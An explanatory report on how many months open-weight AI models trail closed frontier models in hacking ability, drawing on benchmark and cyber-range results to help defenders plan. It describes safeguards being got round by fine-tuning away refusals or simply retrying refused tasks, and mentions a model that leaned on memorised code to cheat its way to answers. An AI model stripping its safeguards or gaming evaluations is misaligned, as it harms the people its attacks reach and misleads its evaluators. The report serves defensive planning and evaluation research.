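# How long open-weight AI models take to match the hacking ability of closed frontier models, and how to plan by that lag

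## What the lag measures and why defenders plan around it

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through a service that the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best-known closed models. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

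Both open-weight and closed AI models can now find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them, which helps both the people who defend computer systems and the people who attack them. So far the newest hacking abilities have appeared in closed models first, and open-weight models have reached similar levels some months later. The lag is the number of months between a closed model first showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026.

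Some lag is to be expected. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect": the developer with the most money reaches a given level of performance first, and smaller ones follow as better training methods reduce the computing power needed. Very few criminals will ever train their own models, but they do not need to once one of those smaller developers publishes its weights, because the capability is then available to anyone who can run the model.

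### What a provider controls, and what ends with publication

Access to models ranges from use inside one company to the release of weights, data and code together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line at the point where the public can download the weights. Before that point, a provider can monitor what customers do, ban accounts, withdraw the model, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and stop or divert the suspicious ones. These controls depend on traffic passing through the provider's computers, so a developer who publishes the weights gives them up for good. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that the developer also loses rate limits, and that investigators have a hard time tracing an attack to a model that ran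 on the attacker's own machine and left no record with anyone else.

Anthropic's June 2026 release gives an idea of how much of a model's ability a classifier can hold back. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed flagged cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Hacker News (2026). A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The difference in what the two groups could do came from the service around the model.

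Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will still refuse some of them, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can, within minutes, undo current methods of fine-tuning a model against misuse. Often, retraining isn't necessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by trying again. A more durable defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining as defences added afterwards. It is probably harder to apply to hacking, because so much of the skill is ordinary programming.

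Nobody can recall published weights, because each download is a complete working model that its holder can pass on and keep running on a private machine, whatever the developer does next. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a model, which the same report considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Low-skilled criminals are presumably the most likely to give up when the obvious link is dead, but a takedown will stop fewer of them if copies have already spread to other sites.

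### What a criminal-tier uplift finding describes

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools already available. A criminal-tier uplift finding is a test result indicating that a model would materially help attackers with little money or skill. Zhang distinguishes three methods of testing for uplift. In automated assessments, the model attempts tasks by itself; in red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful help out of it; and in uplift trials, testers compare people who have the model with people who do not. Only uplift trials measure uplift directly. With the other two methods, testers must infer what a poorly equipped criminal would manage from what the model or the specialist managed.

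That step is often weak because testers tend to describe the attacker vaguely. Zhang proposes specifying six things about the attacker beforehand: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and the time the attacker is willing to spend. A criminal-tier finding would assume an attacker who ranks low on most of these. If experts worked for several weeks to get a result from a model, the result supports a claim about experts with that much time. Testers would still have to show that a novice could have got the same help.

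Testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in July 2026 when they compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives the purpose as reducing refusals and measuring maximal capability, and notes that the public versions of the closed models keep their safeguards on. The practice makes sense because a model that refuses half its tasks will score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, which is what an open-weight rival will eventually reproduce.

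A criminal-tier uplift finding about a closed model therefore mostly describes a future risk when it is published. It measures what the model can do, but an ordinary criminal customer can't get all of that from it. How much they can get is hard to say, because hosted safeguards are imperfect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that users may probe or bypass them, though a customer who tries this risks losing the account. The finding starts to apply to unrestricted actors, meaning people who use a model with no provider able to monitor, refuse or ban them, when an open-weight model matches the closed model's ability.

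### The basic planning rule

This gives defenders a simple sum:

> date of relevance to unrestricted actors = date the closed model showed the capability + lag

If a closed model shows a capability on 10 January and the lag is six months, defenders should expect unrestricted actors to have it from about 10 July. Their planning horizon is the time they assume they have before that happens. If they wait for the testers to publish, and the results come out on 10 March, they have four months left.

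AISI measures the lag because, in its account, the gap between closed and open-weight models provides "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. For example, they can use a closed model to find and fix holes in their own software before attackers have an equivalent. But a hospital or small firm that cannot get the closed model must prepare with older tools.

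Preparation time can also be shorter than the lag. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that protective measures depend on the time between a laboratory disclosing a dangerous capability to governments and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible actors. If a laboratory waits three months to disclose a result, everyone else has three months less to prepare.

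The rule assumes that the next lag will resemble the last few, but AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The rule also assumes that attackers first get access through published weights. They might find another route sooner, such as stolen weights or a reseller, so Commey dates access from whichever route opens earliest. Commey also expects opportunistic attackers to have fewer such routes than sophisticated ones. If that is right, the lag better predicts when petty criminals will get access than when states or large gangs will, since the latter may get it much earlier.

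### Months and points

News about open-weight models often reports the score gap, which is the difference in test results between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. The score gap can change quite differently from the lag.

On a hypothetical hacking test with a top score of 100, the best closed model scores 20 in January, 30 in July, 50 the following January and 80 the July after that. Open-weight models reach each of these scores six months later.

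| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 points | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 points | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 80 | 50 | 30 points | 6 months |

The score gap triples in a year while the lag stays at six months. Open-weight developers have not slowed down. The gap grows because the closed frontier, the best capability any closed model had shown by a given date, is rising faster than before, and the gap equals whatever the frontier gained in the last six months. If closed models had stalled instead, the gap would have closed without extra effort from anyone.

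The research institute Epoch AI publishes both the time lag and the score gap for general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks and is not specific to hacking. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. In October 2025, it had reported a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Converting the lag into a score gap, or the reverse, requires knowing how fast frontier models were improving.

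The planning rule works only with the lag, because a score gap gives no date. UK AISI and CAISI reported a score gap when they said that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent closed models. A score gap is still useful because it indicates how much better a defender's closed tools are today than the open-weight model an unrestricted attacker could be using against them.

### Where the clock starts and stops

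Two careful teams can look at the same models and report different lags, because the definition leaves several things open.

Analysts may disagree about which closed model came first. If an open-weight model matches a closed model released in April, but another company's closed model had reached that level in January, the lag should run from January. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry therefore looks up when the closed frontier as a whole reached the open-weight model's score. Unreleased models are harder to account for. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short.

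The lag can be measured from when the developer's staff see the capability in internal tests, when a few outsiders get access, or when the public does. These dates can be far apart. Anthropic previewed its Mythos-class models before offering one for general use, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

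There are also two possible end dates for the lag, because companies that publish weights often sell hosted access first. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) dates the Kimi model's release to October 2026 and its open weights to November. Between those dates the company could have banned users, but it might have chosen not to. UK AISI and CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K3 before its weights were out and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. A lenient host may be nearly as useful to a criminal as a download, but an actor needs the weights to be strictly unrestricted.

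The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates every model's score, which shows how much of a difference could be luck. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these redraws. This test is lenient, since a model that is probably somewhat weaker can still pass. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

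An invented timeline shows how far such choices can pull the number apart:

- 1 January: a developer's staff find that their new closed model can carry out a certain kind of attack.
- 1 March: selected defenders get access to it.
- 1 May: the developer releases it to the public, with safeguards.
- 1 September: another company offers an equally capable model as a hosted service.
- 1 October: that company publishes the weights.

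| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 1 January | Weights, 1 October | 9 months |
| Limited access, 1 March | Weights, 1 October | 7 months |
| Public release, 1 May | Hosted launch, 1 September | 4 months |

Each of these lags is correct under its own convention, though a stricter match rule could lengthen all of them. Planners make mistakes when they add a lag from one convention to a date from another. Adding nine months to the public release date gives 1 February of the next year, four months after unrestricted actors got the weights. Adding four months to the internal test date gives 1 May, which is five months too early and wastes effort but leaves nobody exposed. A planner concerned with unrestricted actors should measure the lag up to the release of the weights, starting from the same kind of event that dates the finding.

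## Tests on single hacking tasks

The simplest way to compare an open-weight model with a closed one is to give both the same short hacking problems and count how many each solves. Testers can run hundreds of attempts cheaply, and a program can check the answers. But a real attack combines many such steps, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the attack.

### AISI's 70 tasks

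AISI used 70 tasks from a suite of 96 for its July 2026 comparison, because it had older results for those 70. They cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. AISI grades them by the kind of person who could typically solve them.

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
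| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at every task and could read and write a total of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 was level with its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, although the expert level has so few tasks that solving one of them every time instead of never raises the score by 12.5 points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability to be on par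 with Opus 4.6's. The upper end of AISI's published range, seven months, comes from a simulated company network.

AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shortened since then, but the 2026 figures come from only two open-weight models.

AISI measured the lag in months by counting the time between the open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model to score about the same. Testers using this method don't have to assume how much progress a point on the test represents. This helps because ten points among easy tasks may represent much less progress than ten points among hard ones.

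The method measures lag from the release dates of closed models, so a small difference in performance can change the result by months. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse and matched Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, its lag would have been seven months instead of four. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI reran the models on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

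The lag also grows between open-weight releases and shrinks when a better open-weight model comes out, so measuring it on a release day gives its low point. When V4-Pro came out in April, it roughly matched Opus 4.5, a closed model that was then five months old. Going by AISI's two results, open-weight users got nothing better until GLM-5.2 arrived in mid-June, when Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months old. GLM-5.2 cut the lag to four months.

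AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a criminal budgets in money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one Opus 4.5 run cost as much as about 45 V4-Pro runs. Extra runs help with tasks a model solves occasionally, but not with tasks it can never solve. Comparing models at equal cost might therefore match an open-weight model with a newer closed one and give a shorter lag.

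### When the open-weight model lacks the ability

AISI's tasks can be used to measure the lag because both open-weight and closed models can do a fair number of them. Exploiting a modern web browser was much harder for open-weight models. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of the bug and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the bug, only turn it into a working attack.

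Many earlier tests counted a crash as success. ExploitBench has 16 milestones, from running the faulty code, through crashing the program, to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. A grading program runs each submission and checks which milestones it reached. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run, and counted the best result.

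In May 2026 the three open-weight models in the test, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, could often reach the faulty code and sometimes trigger the bug, but none achieved code execution. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, achieved it on 18 of the 41 bugs. The publicly available closed models were barely better than the open-weight ones at code execution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved it on one bug, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

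UK AISI and CAISI used the same benchmark to assess Kimi K3 in July. The model scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 earned its whole score below the benchmark's highest level, code execution, which it achieved on none of the 41 bugs. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

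A matched comparison can still give a lag for the overall score, using an older closed model that also scored about 32%. It could not give one for code execution, because no open-weight model had achieved it yet. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, so by late July the lag for this ability was at least three and a half months. If the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured on other tasks also applied here, open-weight models would achieve code execution between August and November.

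Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, at the early end of that range. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British AISI, found that the model achieved code execution on 7 of the 41 bugs, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reached a similar view in its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as strong at building complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview was.

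| Test date | Model | Bugs with code execution, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 |
| May 2026 | GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 | 0 each |
| July 2026 | Strongest closed models, average | 20 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 0 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 7 |

The lag for achieving code execution at all was roughly four to five months, counted from the limited release of Mythos Preview. The lag for achieving it as often as Mythos Preview must be longer, though the table exaggerates the difference because the Japanese testers gave GLM-5.3 one run per bug, while Lee and Brumley gave Mythos Preview three. The longer lag matters to an attacker who needs to break one particular target reliably, but an attacker who can choose among many targets may need only one success. GLM-5.3 cost the Japanese testers an estimated $16.57 per bug, compared with about $204 for each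 Mythos Preview run in May.

The change also came quickly. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's count, and GLM-5.3, released two months later, scored 54.4%. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that both used the same base model. Z.ai got the improvement from further training. An open-weight model that scores zero on some ability may thus be one round of training away from having it, so a zero is not good evidence of a long lag. AISI's more recent tests suggest that its July estimate has broadly held.

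The same day's figures showed that GLM-5.3 had caught up on another test, CyberGym. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's results, with GLM-5.3 at 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Lee and Brumley's description of CyberGym explains most of the difference between the two tests. CyberGym counts a task as solved when the model reproduces a bug by crashing the program, and crashes are near the bottom of the ExploitBench ladder. CyberGym can no longer separate the leading models, and a lag of about two months on it doesn't indicate how soon criminals will be able to take over a browser.

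### Results from smaller testers

Tests by companies and individual researchers show the same split between easier and harder work. When GLM-5.2 was released in June, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Taken alone, those results would put the lag near zero, but neither task requires the model to carry out an attack.

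*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. The model showed comparable technical depth on bounded tasks, solving three that needed several steps of exploitation and some recovery from failed first attempts. It solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, where it often completed the early reconnaissance or the first break-in but then failed to build on it. It also solved none of the open-ended research problems on real software. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so Irregular's overall placing implies a lag of four to six months, close to AISI's.

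Irregular's later result for GLM-5.3 gives a longer lag of eight months, from December to August. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2. Open-weight models seem to catch up later on long attacks than on single tasks, at least in Irregular's tests.

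Noah Lebovic's results are much more favourable to open-weight models. Lebovic built ten scenarios in which a model must break into an application, such as a shop, a bank or a camera, through an unpublished vulnerability, so a model couldn't have learned the answer in training. GLM-5.1 came out ahead of Opus 4.6, which was then less than three months old. But each model had only one run at each of the ten scenarios, so a couple of lucky runs could reverse the order.

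Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, then tried the newly released V4-Pro. It was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own, but it approached the scenarios differently and succeeded in different places. Taking the better of the two models' results in each scenario, the pair matched the newer Opus 4.7. This comparison favors the pair, which had two chances at each scenario while Opus 4.7 had one. But an attacker can easily run both open-weight models, since it is usually obvious which break-in worked, and a full round cost $3.57 with V4-Pro, compared with $129.24 with Opus 4.7. Tests that score one model at a time, as AISI's do, don't measure this combined ability.

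In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo compared how well models find bugs. Open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder software, but Iozzo found that a good harness closed most of the gap. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a program, look at the result and try again. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on all the software tested. Because it has the same base model as GLM-5, Iozzo concludes that training after the base model is finished matters more than the model's architecture. Z.ai's progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 fits that conclusion well.

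### How much the harness adds

If a better harness can make up for a weaker model, keeping the best models closed delays attackers by less than the lag suggests, because they could improve the harness around a model they already have. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the ability to attack belongs to the model and the harness together, and that governments overlook this when they restrict access to particular models.

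Their main experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines. With the full harness, the system found all nine. Without the parts they had built by hand, the same model couldn't trigger any, although it did point to two of the faulty lines.

This is weaker evidence about criminals than it looks. The hand-built parts, which included pattern searches and a stock of prepared inputs, did nearly all the work. The model's one credited discovery duplicated one that another part of the system had already made. Riegler and colleagues had also improved the harness over five versions against those same nine bugs, and they say the perfect score doesn't estimate what the system could do elsewhere. The experiment shows that testers can credit a model with work its harness did, but not that a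 harness can turn a weak model into a strong attacker.

Better evidence comes from AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for good harnesses. Riegler and colleagues report that with the model held fixed, pass rates on a set of 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser, which the vendor confirmed. The search took seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors, which is well beyond a petty criminal's means. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post by Niels Provos, describes a cheaper method. Provos built a workflow for finding vulnerabilities, used it to reproduce some of the discoveries that had made the newest closed models famous, and found new vulnerabilities. GLM-5.1 was among the models that could run the workflow, but a small local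 model could not, so the harness still needed a fairly capable model.

One objection is that Provos and the AgentFlow team are experts. Riegler and colleagues address this objection in their own work. Their harness took months to design and required a good knowledge of how software fails, and the small model found almost nothing without it, so restricting the best models might still hold back a typical attacker. They accept that this barrier is real but consider it largely irrelevant to policy, which they see as aimed at states and organised crime. That answer doesn't work for a finding of criminal-tier uplift, because such a finding concerns people with little skill, and the barrier does hold them back.

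Their other answer, that people can use a published harness without being able to build one, is better. Defenders are already publishing their designs, for good reasons. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has described how it built a system for auditing code, starting from about 450 lines of instructions, and advises others to make theirs work with any model. A novice would still have to turn the bugs such a system finds into a usable attack, but each published design removes some of the work.

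Models may also be coming to need less elaborate harnesses. PentesterLab (2026) notes that the security firm Winfunc has been removing parts of its harness because current models can do more of the reasoning that the harness used to spell out. That would further lower the expertise needed for hacking. A low-skilled criminal would then depend less on a good harness and more on a good model, so the release date of the weights would again be the date to plan by.

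Harnesses have limits, too. Lee and Brumley tried prompting models mid-task, for example when a model had gone a long time without submitting anything. With the prompting, GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the ladder on 22 bugs instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with errors. None of the three open-weight models got past the middle with prompting. No harness in that test brought the public models close to Mythos Preview. A harness seems to help most when a model has the knowledge but keeps failing in the execution, and it is much less likely to supply an ability the model lacks. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports that many failures in a study by Tarun Koyalwar came from execution rather than missing knowledge.

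### How weak elicitation lengthens the measured lag

Testers, like attackers, have to work to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Poor elicitation can lower a model's score and hide an ability that a determined user would find.

The Japanese institute nearly published a badly wrong result in this way. In its first run on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working attack it had written for them would have earned nothing. They then changed three settings for how the harness handled the model's reasoning, such as whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22.

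Going by the first result alone, GLM-5.3 would have appeared not to have matched Opus 4.8 yet, and its lag would still have been growing. The same weights overtook Opus 4.8 in the second result. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't say which mattered most. CAISI scored the same model at about 9.8, but it kept the best of three runs.

If testers elicit the open-weight model less well than the closed one, its score comes out too low, so it matches an older closed model and the measured lag is too long. AISI says that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get more out of them. It is hard to say how many months this adds to the lag, because a small correction might leave GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 or might raise it just enough to match the next closed model up. If testers elicit both models equally badly,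 the error could go either way, since a better harness might help the closed model more.

Matched comparisons can also err in the opposite direction, because the new open-weight model has had more time than the older closed one to learn published vulnerabilities and their fixes in training. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on bugs it had planted in open-source code, Pogorelec reports, remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, but if the newer model remembers more, it will score too well and the lag will look too short. Unpublished vulnerabilities such as Lebovic's remove much of this advantage, and open-weight models still did well on them.

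For defenders, overestimating the lag is more dangerous than underestimating it. An estimate can be too long from the start, or become too long later because a better harness can improve the performance of weights that people have already downloaded. If GLM-5.3's users had fixed those three settings a month after its release, its practical ability would have jumped without any new model for defenders to notice.

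## Tests on simulated company networks

Someone who breaks into a company's network rarely finds what they want on the first machine. They have to find out what else is on the network, steal passwords, move between machines and recover when something fails. Testers reproduce this with a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. They give the model a goal and some hacking tools, then leave it alone. Because the person running the model has so little to do, range results are more direct evidence than single-task results of what unskilled criminals could do with it.

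Ranges take a lot of work to build, and a single run can last many hours. Testers have only a handful of ranges and usually run each model about ten times per range. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence about the lag than its single-task results because it has so few ranges.

### The Last Ones

AISI's main range in the first half of 2026 was The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in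 AISI's main comparison on single tasks.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. That gap sets the upper end of AISI's July estimate of the lag. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the closed frontier for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was therefore more than seven months, compared with five on single tasks. This longer lag matters little for planning now, because GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4-Pro and an attacker would use the better model.

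GLM-5.2's lag also grew over the course of the attack. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other and kept pace with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, until step 11, then stalled. Its lag was about four months for the first third of the attack and nearly seven months for the whole attack. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios showed the same pattern.

AISI can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The cause affects the length of the lag. If GLM-5.2 lacked the skill, attackers had to wait for a better model, but if it was losing track of its plan, a harness with better memory might have got it past step 11 without a new release.

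When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, the model failed a range called Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure gave little information about its ability to attack industrial systems. By May, a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

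In July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 runs. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them finished the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

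The Last Ones is an easy network in some respects. AISI guaranteed a route to the database by planting one. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences.

### Three ways to date Kimi K3's match

Kimi K3's ten runs support quite different lags, depending on what counts as matching a closed model.

If one complete attack is enough to count as a match, the lag is just over three months to Kimi K3's release as a hosted service and a little more than three and a half months to the planned release of its weights. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Measuring instead from a closed model on general sale makes little difference, because GPT-5.5 also dates from April and also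 finished 3 of 10 runs.

If matching a closed model means making the same average progress, Kimi K3 has matched Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview. It averaged 17 steps, while in AISI's April results Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag until the release of Kimi K3's weights is between five and six months.

A stricter planner might measure the lag until an open-weight model can finish the attack in more than half of its runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs by May. Kimi K3 was far below that rate, so this lag was still growing in July.

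| What counts as a match | Closed model | Date of closed model | Kimi K3's lag to the planned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete attack | Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 3½ months |
| Similar average progress | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Success in most attempts | Newer Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | Not yet matched |

The first two rows differ because of a single run, Kimi K3's complete attack, which counts as 32 steps in the model's average. The other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6 managed. Kimi K3's typical attempt therefore resembled a February model's, although its best resembled an April model's.

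With only ten runs, a first success depends heavily on luck. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, a set of ten runs will contain no success about 35% of the time. If that had happened in July, the first-success lag would have kept growing until a later open-weight model finished the range. If that model had been Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the lag would have been about seven months.

The same problem affects the date of the closed model. If Opus 4.6 could finish the range one time in twenty, the lag should be counted from February, but ten runs would all fail about 60% of the time. A larger token budget might also have revealed an earlier success. AISI found that models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and that recent models gained the most from higher limits.

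Average progress is steadier because every run contributes to it. But it weights all 32 steps equally, even though an attacker who gets only halfway to the database has no data to sell. A model that usually fails early but occasionally finishes can also have the same average as one that usually stops in the middle, though the first is more useful to a criminal.

As with browser exploits, a model's first success seems the better guide for criminals who can choose among many targets. At a true success rate of one in ten, someone who tries ten similar networks has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. When the target is one particular company, each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice and close the hole. A criminal-tier uplift finding mostly concerns criminals who can choose their targets, so its date should probably follow the shorter lag. Testers could make that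 date more certain by running any model that seems close to its first success many more times.

They would also need to track versions. Anthropic's newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the version AISI tested first, and it also finished a range that the earlier version could not. Anyone counting only product launches would miss this improvement and measure the lag for reliable success from the wrong date.

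### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In December 2026 it published results on three of them for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further.

Two of the ranges, Doing Life and Doing Life Advanced, simulate a small company that has followed basic security advice. In Doing Life, every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are switched off, and traffic is cryptographically signed to make tampering harder (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords, and the only target it can reach is a website that AISI deliberately left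 vulnerable. The machines behind the website have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges to steal. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route.

Both models used the same harness, had no internet access and could spend up to 200 million tokens per attempt.

| Range | Attempts per model | Kimi K3.1 Pro finished | Mythos 5 finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 10 | 3 | 2 |
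| Doing Life Advanced | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero Energy | 12 | 0 | 0 |

On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On the advanced version, the two models' average progress was again similar, and Mythos 5 reached step 21 in its best run.

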